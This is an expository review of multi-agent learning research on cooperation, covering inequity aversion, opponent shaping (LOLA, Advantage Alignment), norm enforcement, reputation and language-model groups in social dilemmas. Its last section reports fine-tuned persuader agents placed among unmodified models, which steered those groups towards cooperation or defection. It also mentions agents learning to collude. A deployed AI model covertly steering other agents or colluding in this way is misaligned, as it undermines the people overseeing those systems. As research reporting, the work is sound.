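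Summed rewards also become less informative as groups grow. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, point out that an agent is then rewarded for things it had no part in, so it can't easily tell which of its actions helped. Some agents become lazy and benefit from the others' work. In realistic settings, an agent may also have no access to the others' rewards, for example if they are private.

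### Inequity aversion

Hughes and colleagues instead used a model that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999, in which people dislike unequal outcomes. If player *i* receives *r*ᵢ and there are *N* players, the player's utility is

*U*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − *α*/(*N* − 1) × Σ max(*r*ⱼ − *r*ᵢ, 0) − *β*/(*N* − 1) × Σ max(*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ, 0),

where each sum runs over all the other players *j*. The first penalty applies when others have more than player *i*, and *α* sets its size. The second applies when player *i* has more than others, and *β* sets its size. The researchers loosely call these envy and guilt.

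In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators or two defectors get equal payoffs, so neither penalty applies. When only one player defects, the defector's payoff falls from 5 to 5 − 5*β*, and the cooperator's from 0 to −5*α*. If *β* is above 0.4, defecting on a cooperator yields less than the 3 from cooperating, so mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. Mutual defection remains one too, because a player facing a defector still does better to defect. The game is now a Stag Hunt, in which the cooperative equilibrium has the higher payoff. Envy only lowers the payoff of a cooperator facing a defector, so it can help only if players have some way to punish defectors.

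In games with many steps, players receive rewards at different times, so comparing single steps would make little sense. Hughes and colleagues gave each player a running total, visible to every agent, that shrinks slightly at each step before the latest reward is added. One apple therefore counts for many steps. If a total kept 95 per cent of its value at each step, the contributions of an apple worth 1 would sum to 20 across all steps. This helps explain why a *β* of only 0.05, together with an *α* of 5, gave the strongest results.

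The researchers used two five-player games. In Cleanup, apples grow in a field only if somebody clears waste from a river elsewhere, and a player can't pick apples while cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby, and never grow back in an area that the players have stripped bare. In both games, an agent can fire a beam that lowers its own reward by 1 and its target's by 50.

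Ordinary learners did badly in both Cleanup and Harvest. When all five agents had the guilt penalty, two of them regularly cleaned the river in Cleanup, and the group collected many more apples. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, but envy helped a lot, even when only one of the five agents had it, because that agent fined the others when they picked too much. The fines were large, though, and cancelled much of what the group gained by preserving the apples. Envy did not help in Cleanup, because fining an agent for eating doesn't teach it to clean.

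Inequity penalties seem to work by giving agents an early signal that they are overharvesting. Overharvesting brings extra apples now and scarcity much later, so it is hard for an agent to learn that one causes the other. The penalty arrives at about the same time as the extra apples. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalty, its benefits disappeared.

They also describe the agents with the guilt penalty as "quite exploitable", because cooperation in Cleanup depended on nearly every agent having it. A free rider can eat apples while the others clean. Inequity aversion is more selective than a summed reward in the prisoner's dilemma, but agents with it could still be exploited in a larger game.

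### Learning that accounts for the partner's learning

An agent that maximises only its own reward can also learn to cooperate if its learning rule accounts for how its behaviour affects what its partner learns. This approach is called opponent shaping. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first such method, LOLA.

A naive learner treats its partner's policy as fixed. A LOLA agent instead assumes that its partner is about to make one naive learning step, and tries to increase the payoff it will get after that step. Let *x* be a parameter of the agent's policy, *y* a parameter of the partner's policy, *V*₁ and *V*₂ their expected payoffs, and *η* the assumed size of the partner's step. The agent changes *x* in proportion to

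∂*V*₁/∂*x* + *η* × ∂*V*₁/∂*y* × ∂²*V*₂/∂*x*∂*y*.

The first term is the slope that a naive learner would follow. In the second, ∂*V*₁/∂*y* is how much the agent gains if *y* rises, and ∂²*V*₂/∂*x*∂*y* is how much raising *x* increases the partner's incentive to raise *y*. If the partner has many parameters, the second term sums the effects through all of them.

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, this extra term makes LOLA push the agent towards defection faster than naive learning does. From the earlier slope calculation, the partner's payoff changes with its own probability of cooperating, *q*, at a rate of −(1 + *p*), where *p* is the agent's probability of cooperating. The partner's incentive to defect therefore grows as the agent cooperates more, and the extra term is −*η*(4 − *p*).

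Repetition changes this because the agent can also adjust *r*, the difference between its probabilities of cooperating after the partner cooperates and after the partner defects. Counting only the next-round response, as before, the partner's slope becomes −(1 + *p*) + *dr*(4 − *q*), where *d* is the discount factor. Raising *r* by one unit raises this slope by *d*(4 − *q*), and the agent gains 4 − *p* for each unit by which *q* rises. The extra term for *r* is therefore

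*η* × (4 − *p*) × *d* × (4 − *q*).

If both players cooperate half the time and *d* is 0.9, this is about 11*η*. A naive learner facing a partner that chooses at random gains nothing by changing *r*, so it never develops the retaliation that would make cooperation worthwhile. A LOLA agent becomes more reciprocal before reciprocity increases its reward.

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays −1 each, mutual defection −2 each, and a lone defector gets 0 while the cooperator gets −3. Each policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Over 50 training runs, pairs of LOLA agents played tit-for-tat with a probability of 81 per cent, compared with 20.8 per cent for pairs of naive learners. Despite the second figure, naive learners rarely cooperated,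 and they averaged −1.98, almost exactly the payoff for mutual defection. When the agents had to estimate the slopes from sampled games, LOLA's figure fell to 66.4 per cent.

The next table shows average payoffs for different pairs of learners. A second-order LOLA agent assumes that its partner uses LOLA.

| First learner | Second learner | First learner's payoff | Second learner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
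| Naive | Naive | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA | Naive | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA | LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |
| LOLA | Second-order LOLA | −1.14 | −1.17 |

A naive learner does better with a LOLA partner than with another naive learner, but the LOLA agent takes the larger share. Two LOLA agents do better still, and neither gains by switching to the second-order version. Foerster and colleagues didn't test whether a more thorough search could find a way to exploit LOLA.

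One practical problem with LOLA is that the original version needs access to the partner's parameters. In the Coin Game, each of two players can take coins of either colour, but taking the other player's colour hurts that player. About 80 per cent of the coins LOLA agents took were their own colour when they had this access, but only about 60 per cent were when they had to estimate the partner's policy from its behaviour. Naive learners took coins of both colours indiscriminately.

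LOLA also assumes that the partner is naive, which is false if both players use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls this "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without being shaped itself. LOLA can also move agents away from policies at which ordinary learning would stop. Later methods tried to fix these faults. One of them, Stable Opponent Shaping, combines LOLA with a more stable learning rule that has strong convergence guarantees (*LOQA*, 2024). But LOLA's computation grows with the square of the number of parameters, which, as Piche and colleagues note, makes it impractical for large language models.

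### Advantage Alignment

Duque and colleagues' method, Advantage Alignment, assumes that the partner tries to maximise its own reward and is more likely to choose actions with higher expected value. An agent can then influence its partner by changing the expected value of the partner's actions, without predicting the partner's learning step.

The method uses advantages, which measure how much better a player's expected result is after the chosen actions than it was before. Let *A*₁(*t*) and *A*₂(*t*) be the agent's and partner's advantages in round *t*. Ordinary training makes an action more likely if *A*₁(*t*) is positive and less likely if it is negative. Advantage Alignment replaces *A*₁(*t*) with

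*C*(*t*) = *A*₁(*t*) + *βd* × *H*(*t*) × *A*₂(*t*).

Here, *β* is the weight of the new term, *d* is again the discount factor, and *H*(*t*) summarises how well recent rounds have gone for the agent:

*H*(*t*) = *dA*₁(*t* − 1) + *d*²*A*₁(*t* − 2) + …

Suppose *β* is 1, *d* is 0.9, and cooperating now costs the agent 1 but gives the partner 3. If the agent's advantage was 2 in the previous round and zero before that, *H* is 1.8 and *C* is −1 + 0.9 × 1.8 × 3, or 3.86. Training therefore makes cooperation more likely, although it costs the agent something now. If the previous advantage was −2 instead, *C* is −5.86, and training makes cooperation less likely. The new term has four possible effects:

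| Recent rounds for the agent | Action's effect on the partner | New term makes the action |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Helps | More likely |
| Good | Hurts | Less likely |
| Bad | Helps | Less likely |
| Bad | Hurts | More likely |

This is reciprocity, but it differs from the kind that Kramár and colleagues programmed into their Sanctioning Agents, which calculated a punishment during play. Advantage Alignment affects only training, and the trained agent has to recognise a defection from what it observes. Duque and colleagues also proved that LOLA and LOQA contain the same kind of product of the two players' advantages, though the proof for LOLA requires a simplifying assumption about the partner's policy.

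The new term is zero at an equilibrium, because every action the players use then has zero advantage. The method therefore doesn't disturb a cooperative equilibrium once agents have found it, but it also can't move them out of mutual defection, which is an equilibrium too. So the agents need to learn reciprocity before they settle into defecting.

### Advantage Alignment with language models

Piche and colleagues adapted the method to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the language model that had learned greedy play under ordinary training. They trained it eight times per game, each time with a different random seed. In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained models played much like tit-for-tat. They cooperated with each other and with a program that always cooperates, and they lost only the opening round against a program that always defects.

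The other two games are harder to summarise because the models were neither fully cooperative nor fully protected. The table gives average rewards per round. In Split No-Comm, the game of dividing hats, books and balls, the cooperator and defector were fixed programs. In Trust-and-Split, the cooperator was a model trained on summed rewards, and the defector was a model trained on its own rewards.

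| Partner of the Advantage Alignment model | Split No-Comm: model, partner | Trust-and-Split: model, partner |
|---|---|---|
| Another Advantage Alignment model | 109.8, 109.8 | 41.6, 41.6 |
| Cooperator | 134.0, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |
| Defector | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |

In Split No-Comm, models trained with Advantage Alignment earned 109.8, about 86 per cent of the 127.5 that two perfect cooperators would earn. Two greedy players already earn 82.5, or 65 per cent, so Advantage Alignment closed about three fifths of the gap between greed and full cooperation. The models also exploited unconditional cooperators, earning more than 127.5 against them. Defectors earned only slightly more than the models when the two played each other, but against unconditional cooperators they earned 141.7 and the cooperators got 68.3.

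The averages combine successful and failed runs. In six of the eight Trust-and-Split runs, the models learned to ask for most of the coins when they held the winning hand and few when they held the losing one. The other two runs became greedy. If those two earned the greedy reward of 27.5, the successful six must have averaged about 46 out of 50. In the failed runs, the models' language also deteriorated, and they often didn't follow the required format.

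To test whether the models could be exploited, Piche and colleagues froze them and trained a new opponent against them in Trust-and-Split, rewarding it only for its own result. On average over eight runs, the opponent learned to cooperate. In three runs against OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort, an opponent trained the same way learned to exploit it. This is good evidence that the models' reciprocity makes cooperation more rewarding for that kind of learner, though another training method might still produce an opponent that exploits them.

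The researchers also removed one part of the method at a time and ran each version three times. Without the new term, the models became greedy in every game. When they no longer trained with stored earlier versions of themselves, they earned 82.7 in Split No-Comm, almost exactly the greedy reward. Stored partners had not helped under ordinary training, so they seem to help only once the learning rule favours reciprocity. In Trust-and-Split, the most important part was comparing each game with others that started from the same random seed, and rewards fell to 27.0 without it. This comparison kept luck in the hands from obscuring the effect of the models' choices.

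If *β* is too small, the models become greedy, and if it is too large, the new term can outweigh the agent's own reward. An agent can then increase the term by doing badly itself and hurting its partner, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. The method failed on another model, Olmo 3 7B Instruct, when the researchers used the settings they had chosen for Qwen. All three runs broke down after about 400 training steps and produced malformed output. Different settings might have worked, but the only published success so far is with one family of models.

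Prompting wasn't a substitute for training. When Piche and colleagues told an untrained model to play tit-for-tat, it did so in the prisoner's dilemma but didn't cooperate reliably in the two splitting games.

### Learning from varied partners

Weis and colleagues' agents learned to cooperate without summed rewards or a special learning rule. They played half their games against simple programs and were not given the partner's identity. Each program had five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, like the policies in the LOLA experiment. As a result, a few programs resembled tit-for-tat, and many hardly responded to the other player.

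The researchers explain the result through extortion, which William Press and Freeman Dyson analysed in the repeated prisoner's dilemma in 2012. An extorting player might cooperate 60 per cent of the time after its partner has cooperated, and never after its partner has defected. With the payoffs used in this report, a partner that always cooperates earns 1.8 per round, while one that always defects soon earns only 1. The partner's best reply is to keep cooperating, even though the extorting player then earns 3.8.

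Extortion works only if the partner adapts. Weis and colleagues therefore tested their explanation in stages, with separately trained agents:

1. They trained an agent only against the random programs. It learned to identify a program's behaviour during a game and switch to the best reply.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, steering it towards cooperation while taking the larger share of the rewards.
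3. They paired two extorting agents and let both continue to learn. Each one's pressure made the other more cooperative, first within a game and then, as training reinforced this behaviour, from one game to the next.

In the third step, extortion gradually turns into mutual cooperation because the trained agents still adapt, and an extorting partner gives them a reason to cooperate. Two rigid copies of the 60 per cent strategy would soon defect on each other for ever. In the earlier calculation, two beginners with a discount factor of 0.9 gain by cooperating if the partner's responsiveness, *r*, is above 0.48. The 60 per cent strategy has an *r* of 0.6, and when both agents respond this strongly, both do better by cooperating more.

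This explanation also fits the two versions of the experiment that ended in mutual defection. In the first, agents played only other learners, so they had no reason to learn how to identify a partner and adapt to it. In the second, agents received a program's five probabilities if the partner was a program, or a signal if it was another learner. They could choose a separate policy for learners without adapting during the game, so other learners had no adaptation to exploit through extortion.

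The new algorithm in these experiments, Predictive Policy Improvement, trains one network to predict actions, observations and rewards. Before each move, the agent uses this network to simulate the next 15 rounds, then favours actions with higher simulated rewards. The formula for weighting actions has the same form as piKL's, but uses the agent's own predicted behaviour instead of human play.

The mechanism worked for agents that used advantage actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, but they were less stable in the staged experiment. The extorting agent scored about 1.25 per round, compared with 1 for mutual cooperation in this version of the game. When two such agents met, they moved towards cooperation at first, but some pairs later returned to defection, depending on the random seed.

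### What each method requires

| Method | Information needed for training | Most players in the experiments | Result against defectors or exploiters | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed rewards | Everyone's rewards | 7 | Loses heavily | Hard to tell which actions helped |
| Inequity aversion | Everyone's rewards, also visible during play | 5 | Guilt alone is exploitable | Fines, if agents use envy |
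| LOLA | Partner's parameters, or an estimate | 2 | Second-order LOLA gains nothing | Computation grows with the square of the parameters |
| Advantage Alignment | Everyone's advantages | 8 | Loses slightly in the splitting games | Sensitive to settings; some runs fail |
| Varied partners | Only the agent's own observations and rewards | 2 | Defects on unresponsive programs, but others can extort its adaptation | Needs a suitable set of partners and many games |

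Advantage Alignment adds little computation. In the experiments of Piche and colleagues, a run took about 6 hours on one H100 graphics processor in the prisoner's dilemma and 48 in Trust-and-Split, the same as ordinary training. Its more serious requirement is access to every agent's rewards. A laboratory that trains all the agents has this access, but two companies that train competing agents may not want to share theirs. The varied-partner method avoids this problem, but its predictive version used 200,000 games for pretraining and another 20,000 in each of 30 phases to learn a game with two actions.

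### From two players to seven

The best evidence that these methods can work in larger groups comes from Advantage Alignment. For more than two players, the rule replaces the partner's advantage with the sum of the other players' advantages. Duque and colleagues tested it in Commons Harvest Open, a seven-player relative of Harvest in which each agent sees only its surroundings. Five copies of a trained agent played with two greedy exploiters. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a baseline trained to exploit the game scores 1, the best agent from ten Advantage Alignment runs scored 1.63, and the best of the other methods scored 0.94.

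How the agent achieved this depended on the weight *β*. At 0.5, agents in most runs learned to eat apples as fast as possible. At 1, each agent guarded a bush, picked its apples with moderate restraint and shot at anyone who approached. At 2, agents moved around the map and left some apples on every bush. This last policy gave the group the most apples when everyone followed it, but greedy agents exploited it. The score of 1.63 came from the bush guards, who succeeded as much by defending territory as by sharing.

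Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, extended Advantage Alignment to eight agents in an economic simulation. Five companies decide how much capital to spend on limiting climate change, and three investors decide which companies to fund. Spending by one company reduces the risk of climate damage for all. Advantage Alignment produced the highest total wealth of the methods compared, with significantly less spending on mitigation.

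With the simulation's original settings, even investors who cared almost nothing about profit hardly changed the outcome. To create a social dilemma, the researchers first had to make spending on mitigation 70 times as effective at reducing risk. The result shows that the method can handle eight agents with different roles, but it doesn't predict how real companies would behave.

Standard Diplomacy also has seven players, but its zero-sum scoring causes a more basic problem. The players' scores always add up to the same total, so an agent trained on the sum of all players' rewards would receive the same reward however it played and would learn nothing.

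Advantage Alignment has a similar difficulty. If the total score is fixed, the seven advantages add up to zero, and the sum of the other six players' advantages is simply −*A*₁(*t*). The rule then becomes

*C*(*t*) = *A*₁(*t*) × (1 − *βd* × *H*(*t*)).

For example, suppose France and Germany attack Italy together, and each gains 0.05 while Italy loses 0.10. The total for everyone except France is −0.05, which doesn't show that Germany gained. The rule gives France less credit for its own gains after a good run and more after a bad one, but it doesn't train France to repay Germany. That would require a separate term for each partner, with a record of how much that partner had helped or harmed France.

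Inequity aversion would still give players less reason to betray an ally for a victory. If a win is worth 1 and everyone else gets nothing, the winner's utility is 1 − *β*. A seven-way draw gives each player 1/7 with no penalty, so a player with *β* above 6/7 would prefer it to winning. But the formula treats all opponents alike, so it wouldn't make players more loyal to one power than to another.

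The varied-partner method depends less on the scoring, but choosing the partners would be much harder in Diplomacy than in the prisoner's dilemma. Five probabilities describe every prisoner's dilemma program that responds only to the previous round. Diplomacy players can differ in which neighbours they trust, how long they hold a grudge, whether they retaliate even when it hurts them, and which support orders they expect. Bakhtin and colleagues varied one trait when they trained Diplodocus with different penalties for departing from human play. This changed how predictably the other players behaved, but it didn't vary their responses to betrayal, which was the variation that mattered in the prisoner's dilemma.

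## Can a group of learners develop and enforce its own norms?

Reciprocity works when the injured player can retaliate. In a larger group, that player may be too weak to do so, or the harm may be spread thinly over everyone, as when one agent strips a shared field of apples. A norm then depends on other members punishing the offender. Enforcement is also a social dilemma, because punishing usually leaves the punisher worse off, while the whole group benefits from the better behaviour that follows. Each member therefore does best if somebody else does the punishing.

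### Who pays for enforcement?

*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2021) examines this problem in a one-step game with ten agents. A contributor gives up 1 unit of reward to add 3 to a common pot, which all participants share equally. A defector takes a share without contributing. An agent can also stay out and receive 1.

If all ten agents contribute, each earns 2. An agent that defects while the other nine contribute earns 2.7. If everybody defects, the pot is empty and staying out is better. But when only two agents take part, a contributor gets back 1.5 of the 3 it adds to the pot, which is more than it put in, so contributing is worthwhile again. Learners therefore tend to cycle from contributing to defecting to staying out, and then back to contributing. When Dong and colleagues trained agents independently in this game, the share of cooperators kept rising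 and falling.

The researchers then added punishers, which contribute and also fine each defector 2, at a cost of 0.35 per fine. Suppose a group has six ordinary contributors, three defectors and one punisher. A defector gains only 0.7 by not contributing, so the fine makes defecting worse than contributing. If all three defectors start to contribute, everyone's share of the pot rises by 0.9. The punisher paid 1.05 for the fines that led to this, and the six ordinary contributors paid nothing towards them.

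Punishers and ordinary contributors add the same amount to the pot and receive the same share of it. When an agent shifts probability from contributing to punishing, its expected payoff therefore changes at a rate of

−*k* × (the sum of the other agents' probabilities of defecting),

where *k* is the cost of punishing one defector. This is negative whenever anybody might defect, so learning turns punishers into ordinary contributors. Once too few punishers remain, defection pays again and the group returns to the original cycle. Dong and colleagues call this a second-order social dilemma. A betrayed player in Diplomacy has a similar reason not to punish.

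One possible remedy is to punish those who don't punish. When punishers also fined contributors who didn't punish, cooperation became stable from some starting points, and one of three simulated groups reached it. But the game treated fining defectors and fining these contributors as a single action. If agents could choose between them, they would save money by fining only the defectors, and the same dilemma would arise over punishing those who don't punish.

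Dong and colleagues instead used homophily, the tendency of similar individuals to associate with each other. Punishers and ordinary contributors both contribute to the pot, so the researchers encouraged them to treat defectors alike too. Whichever type was in the minority switched to the majority's choice with a probability of 0.2. When most contributors punish, this pressure outweighs the payoff lost by punishing. Stable cooperation was then possible from more starting points than with fines for non-punishers, and remained possible when the researchers changed the game's parameters by 20 per cent. However, if most contributors don't punish, the pressure discourages the few who do.

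The researchers tested the idea in Cleanup and Harvest, the river and orchard games described earlier. At each step, an agent could reward, fine or ignore each of the others, giving up a tenth of the amount the recipient gained or lost. An extra training term made agents that behaved similarly in the game give similar rewards and fines.

In one five-agent game of Cleanup, some agents began to reward cleaners after about 2 million steps. Others ate the extra apples without rewarding the cleaners, and the group's total reward fluctuated. From about 3.3 million steps, the homophily term led the others to reward cleaners too. After 3.9 million, three agents ate apples and rewarded the other two for cleaning. Without the term, results were much worse, especially in larger groups. Inequity aversion produced unstable cooperation among five agents in Cleanup and failed among ten in Harvest.

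The agents learned whom to reward, but the researchers supplied the pressure to conform. The design also had to prevent collusion. When agents counted the rewards they received while learning which ones to give, they learned to reward each other constantly, whatever anyone did.

### Learning what the group disapproves of

In Cleanup, only one kind of work helps the group. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) studies groups that must also agree on which work to do.

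In their first game, Allelopathic Harvest, agents eat and replant red, green and blue berries. Each colour grows faster the larger its share of all the berries, so the group does best by planting only one colour. Half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and the other half get twice as much from green. All of them would rather eat than plant. The second game is a version of Cleanup with two kinds of pollution, in which apples grow only if agents clean one kind more than the other.

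An agent takes on the colour of its latest work and turns grey after eating, so others can recognise free riders. It can also zap a nearby agent, which freezes the target for 25 steps. If the target is zapped again while still marked from the first zap, it loses 10 points and is removed for another 25 steps. Agents also gain by zapping rivals near food, so not every zap is a sanction.

Each agent has a classifier, a neural network that predicts whether the group would punish the agent in view. The classifier is trained on a public record of every time one agent could have zapped another, whether or not it did. An agent receives a bonus for zapping an agent that its classifier predicts the group would punish, and a penalty twice as large for zapping any other. For example, if agents have mostly zapped grey agents, zapping a grey one earns the bonus and zapping a red one brings the penalty.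 Early zaps are largely accidental or selfish, but this training strengthens whatever pattern they contain.

Vinitsky and colleagues ran the berry game 20 times and the pollution game 10 times. In both, groups with classifiers coordinated better and earned more than ordinary learners. In the berry game, the most common colour came to cover more than half the patches on average. The total number of zaps stayed about the same in that game and rose in the pollution game, so the gains came from a change in targets rather than from less fighting. Agents became more likely to zap free riders and those planting the wrong colour than those planting the dominant one.

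Some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) includes this kind of arbitrariness in its definition of a norm and proposes three tests that require no knowledge of what agents think. A group must show a regular pattern of behaviour, its members' reactions to one another must maintain that pattern, and similar groups must be able to settle on different patterns. The berry results pass the first and third tests, and the targeted zapping is evidence for the second. Disabling the zapping beam after a group has settled on a colour would test the second more directly, although a norm that agents had internalised could persist without the beam.

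A norm can also become harder to maintain once agents follow it. Vinitsky and colleagues stopped training the classifiers after 50 million steps. When they instead let training continue in the pollution game, the group's rewards rose sharply and then fell. One possible reason is that once nobody commits an offence, a classifier receives no more examples of it and stops classifying it as something the group punishes. The classifier may also learn from accidental punishments of cooperating agents.

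Public information helped too. Agents that learned only from the zaps they saw themselves did better than ordinary learners but worse than those with the full record. The bonus solves the second-order dilemma by design, because it rewards agents for punishing even when doing so would otherwise leave them worse off. These agents therefore learned only what to punish.

### Pointless rules as practice

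In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues fixed the rules in advance and studied how agents learned to enforce and obey them. Eight agents at a time, from a population of twelve, collected berries worth 4 points each. One kind was poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent ate it, other berries became worth only 1 point to that agent. The delay made it hard to learn which berry had caused the harm.

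The researchers compared a condition with no rules, one where the poisonous berry was taboo, and one where a harmless berry was taboo as well, which they call a "silly rule". Eating a taboo berry marked an agent with a colour change that the other agents could see but it couldn't. An agent lost 35 points when it was punished. The punisher normally lost 20, but gained 15 if the target was marked.

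Without rules, agents never learned to avoid the poison. With either set of rules they did, and after the initial learning period their total reward was higher than without rules, even counting the reward lost through punishment. Surprisingly, groups with the extra pointless rule earned the most reward for part of the training. The researchers divided training into ten periods and found a significant advantage in the fourth, fifth and sixth, though the sixth was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The extra rule therefore sped up learning, but there was no clear evidence of a permanent gain.

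The order in which the agents learned explains this. They first stopped punishing unmarked agents, then became better at finding and hitting marked ones, and only then began to avoid taboo berries. A berry is worth at most 4 points and a punished agent loses 35, so eating a harmless taboo berry loses points on average once the chance of punishment exceeds about 11 per cent. While enforcement is unreliable, agents have little reason to obey. A second taboo produces more offenders to practise on, and chasing an offender takes the same skill whatever the offence. To obey, however, an agent has to learn to recognise each forbidden berry.

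Köster and colleagues checked this by removing agents from their groups and placing them in an otherwise empty room with one berry or one marked player. Agents that had trained with the extra rule avoided the poisonous berry more and punished the marked player sooner. Among the 15 populations with only the useful rule, those that punished more early in training tended to spend less time poisoned later (a correlation of −0.79). With both rules, the correlation was weaker (−0.39) and not statistically significant.

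The experiment shows that agents can transfer the skill of enforcement from one rule to another, but not that a group can resolve a social dilemma on its own. Berries were plentiful and the poison harmed only the agent that ate it, so the agents had no conflict of interest over what to eat. The 15-point reward also removed the dilemma over who should punish.

### Reputation without predefined rules

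Groups can also enforce a norm by refusing to help agents with a bad reputation, so members don't have to give up reward to punish them separately. Earlier learning systems usually gave agents rules for assigning reputations or rewarded them for having good ones. *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduced COOPER, in which agents learn both how to judge others and how to act on those judgements.

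Ten agents meet in random pairs. In the donation game, a donor can give up some reward, such as 0.3, to give the recipient a larger one, such as 0.5. Each agent keeps a score between −1 and 1 for every other agent, starting at 0. Before each game, it combines its own scores with those of its neighbours in a fixed social network. It then chooses an action. After the game, it revises its partner's score based on their last two encounters.

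The agents are not told that a high score is good. During training, the program feeds the revised score into the agent's policy, so the game's rewards change both the scoring rules and the choice of actions, and the two can develop together. An additional training term pulls each agent's scores towards the average of its neighbours' scores to make gossip more consistent.

In one test, Song and colleagues placed a single COOPER agent among nine programs that defected unless their partner's score was above 0.5. These programs raised a partner's score by 0.25 each time it cooperated, so cooperating three times was enough if gossip didn't change the score. The COOPER agent learned to cooperate often enough to pass the threshold. When it was well connected in the network, good reports about its partners also spread, and the programs began to cooperate with each other.

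When all ten agents used COOPER, they cooperated more than ordinary learners, which ended up defecting. Removing gossip reduced cooperation, and removing the judgements based on direct encounters eliminated it. In the more complex Coin Game, the improvement was moderate.

The rules that emerged were odd, however. In a network where everyone was connected, agents tended to defect on partners they had just cooperated with and to cooperate after defecting. The Q-learners of Kasberger and colleagues behaved similarly, often cooperating only after both players had defected. Song and colleagues say a norm has emerged when agents converge on a consistent way of judging one another. By that standard these agents had a norm, but not one that rewards cooperation and penalises defection.

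COOPER also makes gossip unusually reliable. Agents automatically pass on their real scores, so they cannot spread false rumours to damage a rival, whereas Diplomacy's rules expressly allow this. They also always know which agent they are dealing with, and anything older than their last two encounters with a partner can influence them only through the score.

### Language models that share a fishery

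Language models might form norms without any training in a game, because of the text they were trained on. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) tested this with groups of models that fished the same lake but weren't told how their actions affected their payoffs.

After each harvest, the lake regrows according to

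*R*′ = *R* + *rR*(1 − *R*/*K*),

where *R* is the remaining stock, *K* is the most the lake can hold and *r* is the growth rate. If half the stock remains in a lake that can hold 100 fish, 5 fish grow back in the harsh environment (*r* = 0.2) and 15 in the rich one (*r* = 0.6). Every agent also has to consume a fixed amount each round, so a group can fail by fishing too little as well as too much.

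Every agent begins with an altruistic or selfish principle, such as preserving the lake for future generations or catching as much as possible while fish are plentiful. Each round, the agents choose how hard to fish and may give up some of their own payoff to punish another agent. They see how well some of the others have done and can imitate the successful ones. They then propose rules in ordinary language and vote on which to adopt.

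The models adapt in context, not through reinforcement learning. Their parameters never change, and a model "imitates" a peer only by reading about that peer's results and taking them into account. The researchers also built a simpler simulation in which rule-based agents did copy the strategies of more successful peers. Without punishment, cooperation in that simulation quickly collapsed.

Gupta and colleagues compared seven models, with ten runs per condition and at most 50 rounds per run. In the rich environment, DeepSeek-R1 groups often lasted all 50 rounds, and they lasted significantly longer than groups of any other model. They adjusted their fishing targets early and cautiously raised them near the end. Groups of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 usually lasted about 30 rounds whatever principles they started with, because they settled early on conservative rules and fished too little. In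 the harsh environment, groups of these three larger models lasted longer when they started with altruistic principles, while groups of the smaller models collapsed early whether or not their starting principles were altruistic.

Voting helped more than imitation. Groups that could vote but not imitate lasted 27.1 rounds on average, compared with 17.6 for groups that could imitate but not vote and 16.2 for groups that could do neither. Imitation can spread overfishing, because the agent with the best recent catch may be the one depleting the lake. These comparisons kept punishment in place, so they don't show how much the models' own sanctions contributed.

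Anagnou and Salge review other experiments that also found large differences between models. In a repeated donation game, new agents wrote their strategies after reading advice from the most successful members of the previous generation. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among copies of GPT-4o. When agents could spend resources to punish others, Claude agents did so sparingly and scored somewhat higher, while Gemini 1.5 Flash agents punished so much that they lost resources.

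Punishment can also enforce a harmful norm, such as one that protects cheats. Anagnou and Salge describe an experiment by Horiguchi and colleagues in which the instructions made agents very bold and vengeful. In two of ten runs, almost all the agents cheated, and those that punished cheating were themselves punished for disrupting order.

### How cooperation and cheating spread

Some behavior spreads between language models without any punishment. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied a ten-round prisoner's dilemma between two teams of five. Team members speak in turn, then vote on whether to cooperate. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-14B, to imitate another model's arguments for cooperation, and placed one or more copies of it among unmodified teammates.

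A team with no trained agents cooperated in 24.8 per cent of rounds. The table shows the results when trained agents joined, and when they could state their votes but not give reasons.

| Trained agents in a team of five | Cooperation with arguments | Cooperation with votes only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 38% |
| 2 | 82% | 44% |
| 3 | 89% | 50% |
| 4 | 98% | 50% |

The arguments therefore mattered more than the trained agents' own votes. Some of the effect lasted after the researchers replaced the trained agents with unmodified ones. Teams that had contained three trained agents cooperated in 82.5 per cent of the later rounds, though the remaining agents could still see the results of earlier rounds. In a different game, agents traded in pairs, so an argument reached only one partner instead of the whole team. Neutral agents in that game rarely traded more successfully with each other until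 trained agents made up half the population.

These teams became more cooperative, but not necessarily better at protecting themselves. Hsing and colleagues removed training examples containing arguments for retaliation, so the trained agents learned to recommend cooperation whatever the other team did. The main welfare measure is the sum of the two teams' scores. A team that cooperates with a defector loses 6 points while the other gains 6, for a total of zero, whereas mutual defection gives a total of −6. A team can therefore improve its result on this measure by letting itself be exploited.

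The same method spread defection. When the researchers trained an agent to argue against cooperation and placed it among unmodified Llama models, cooperation fell from 62 to 13 per cent.

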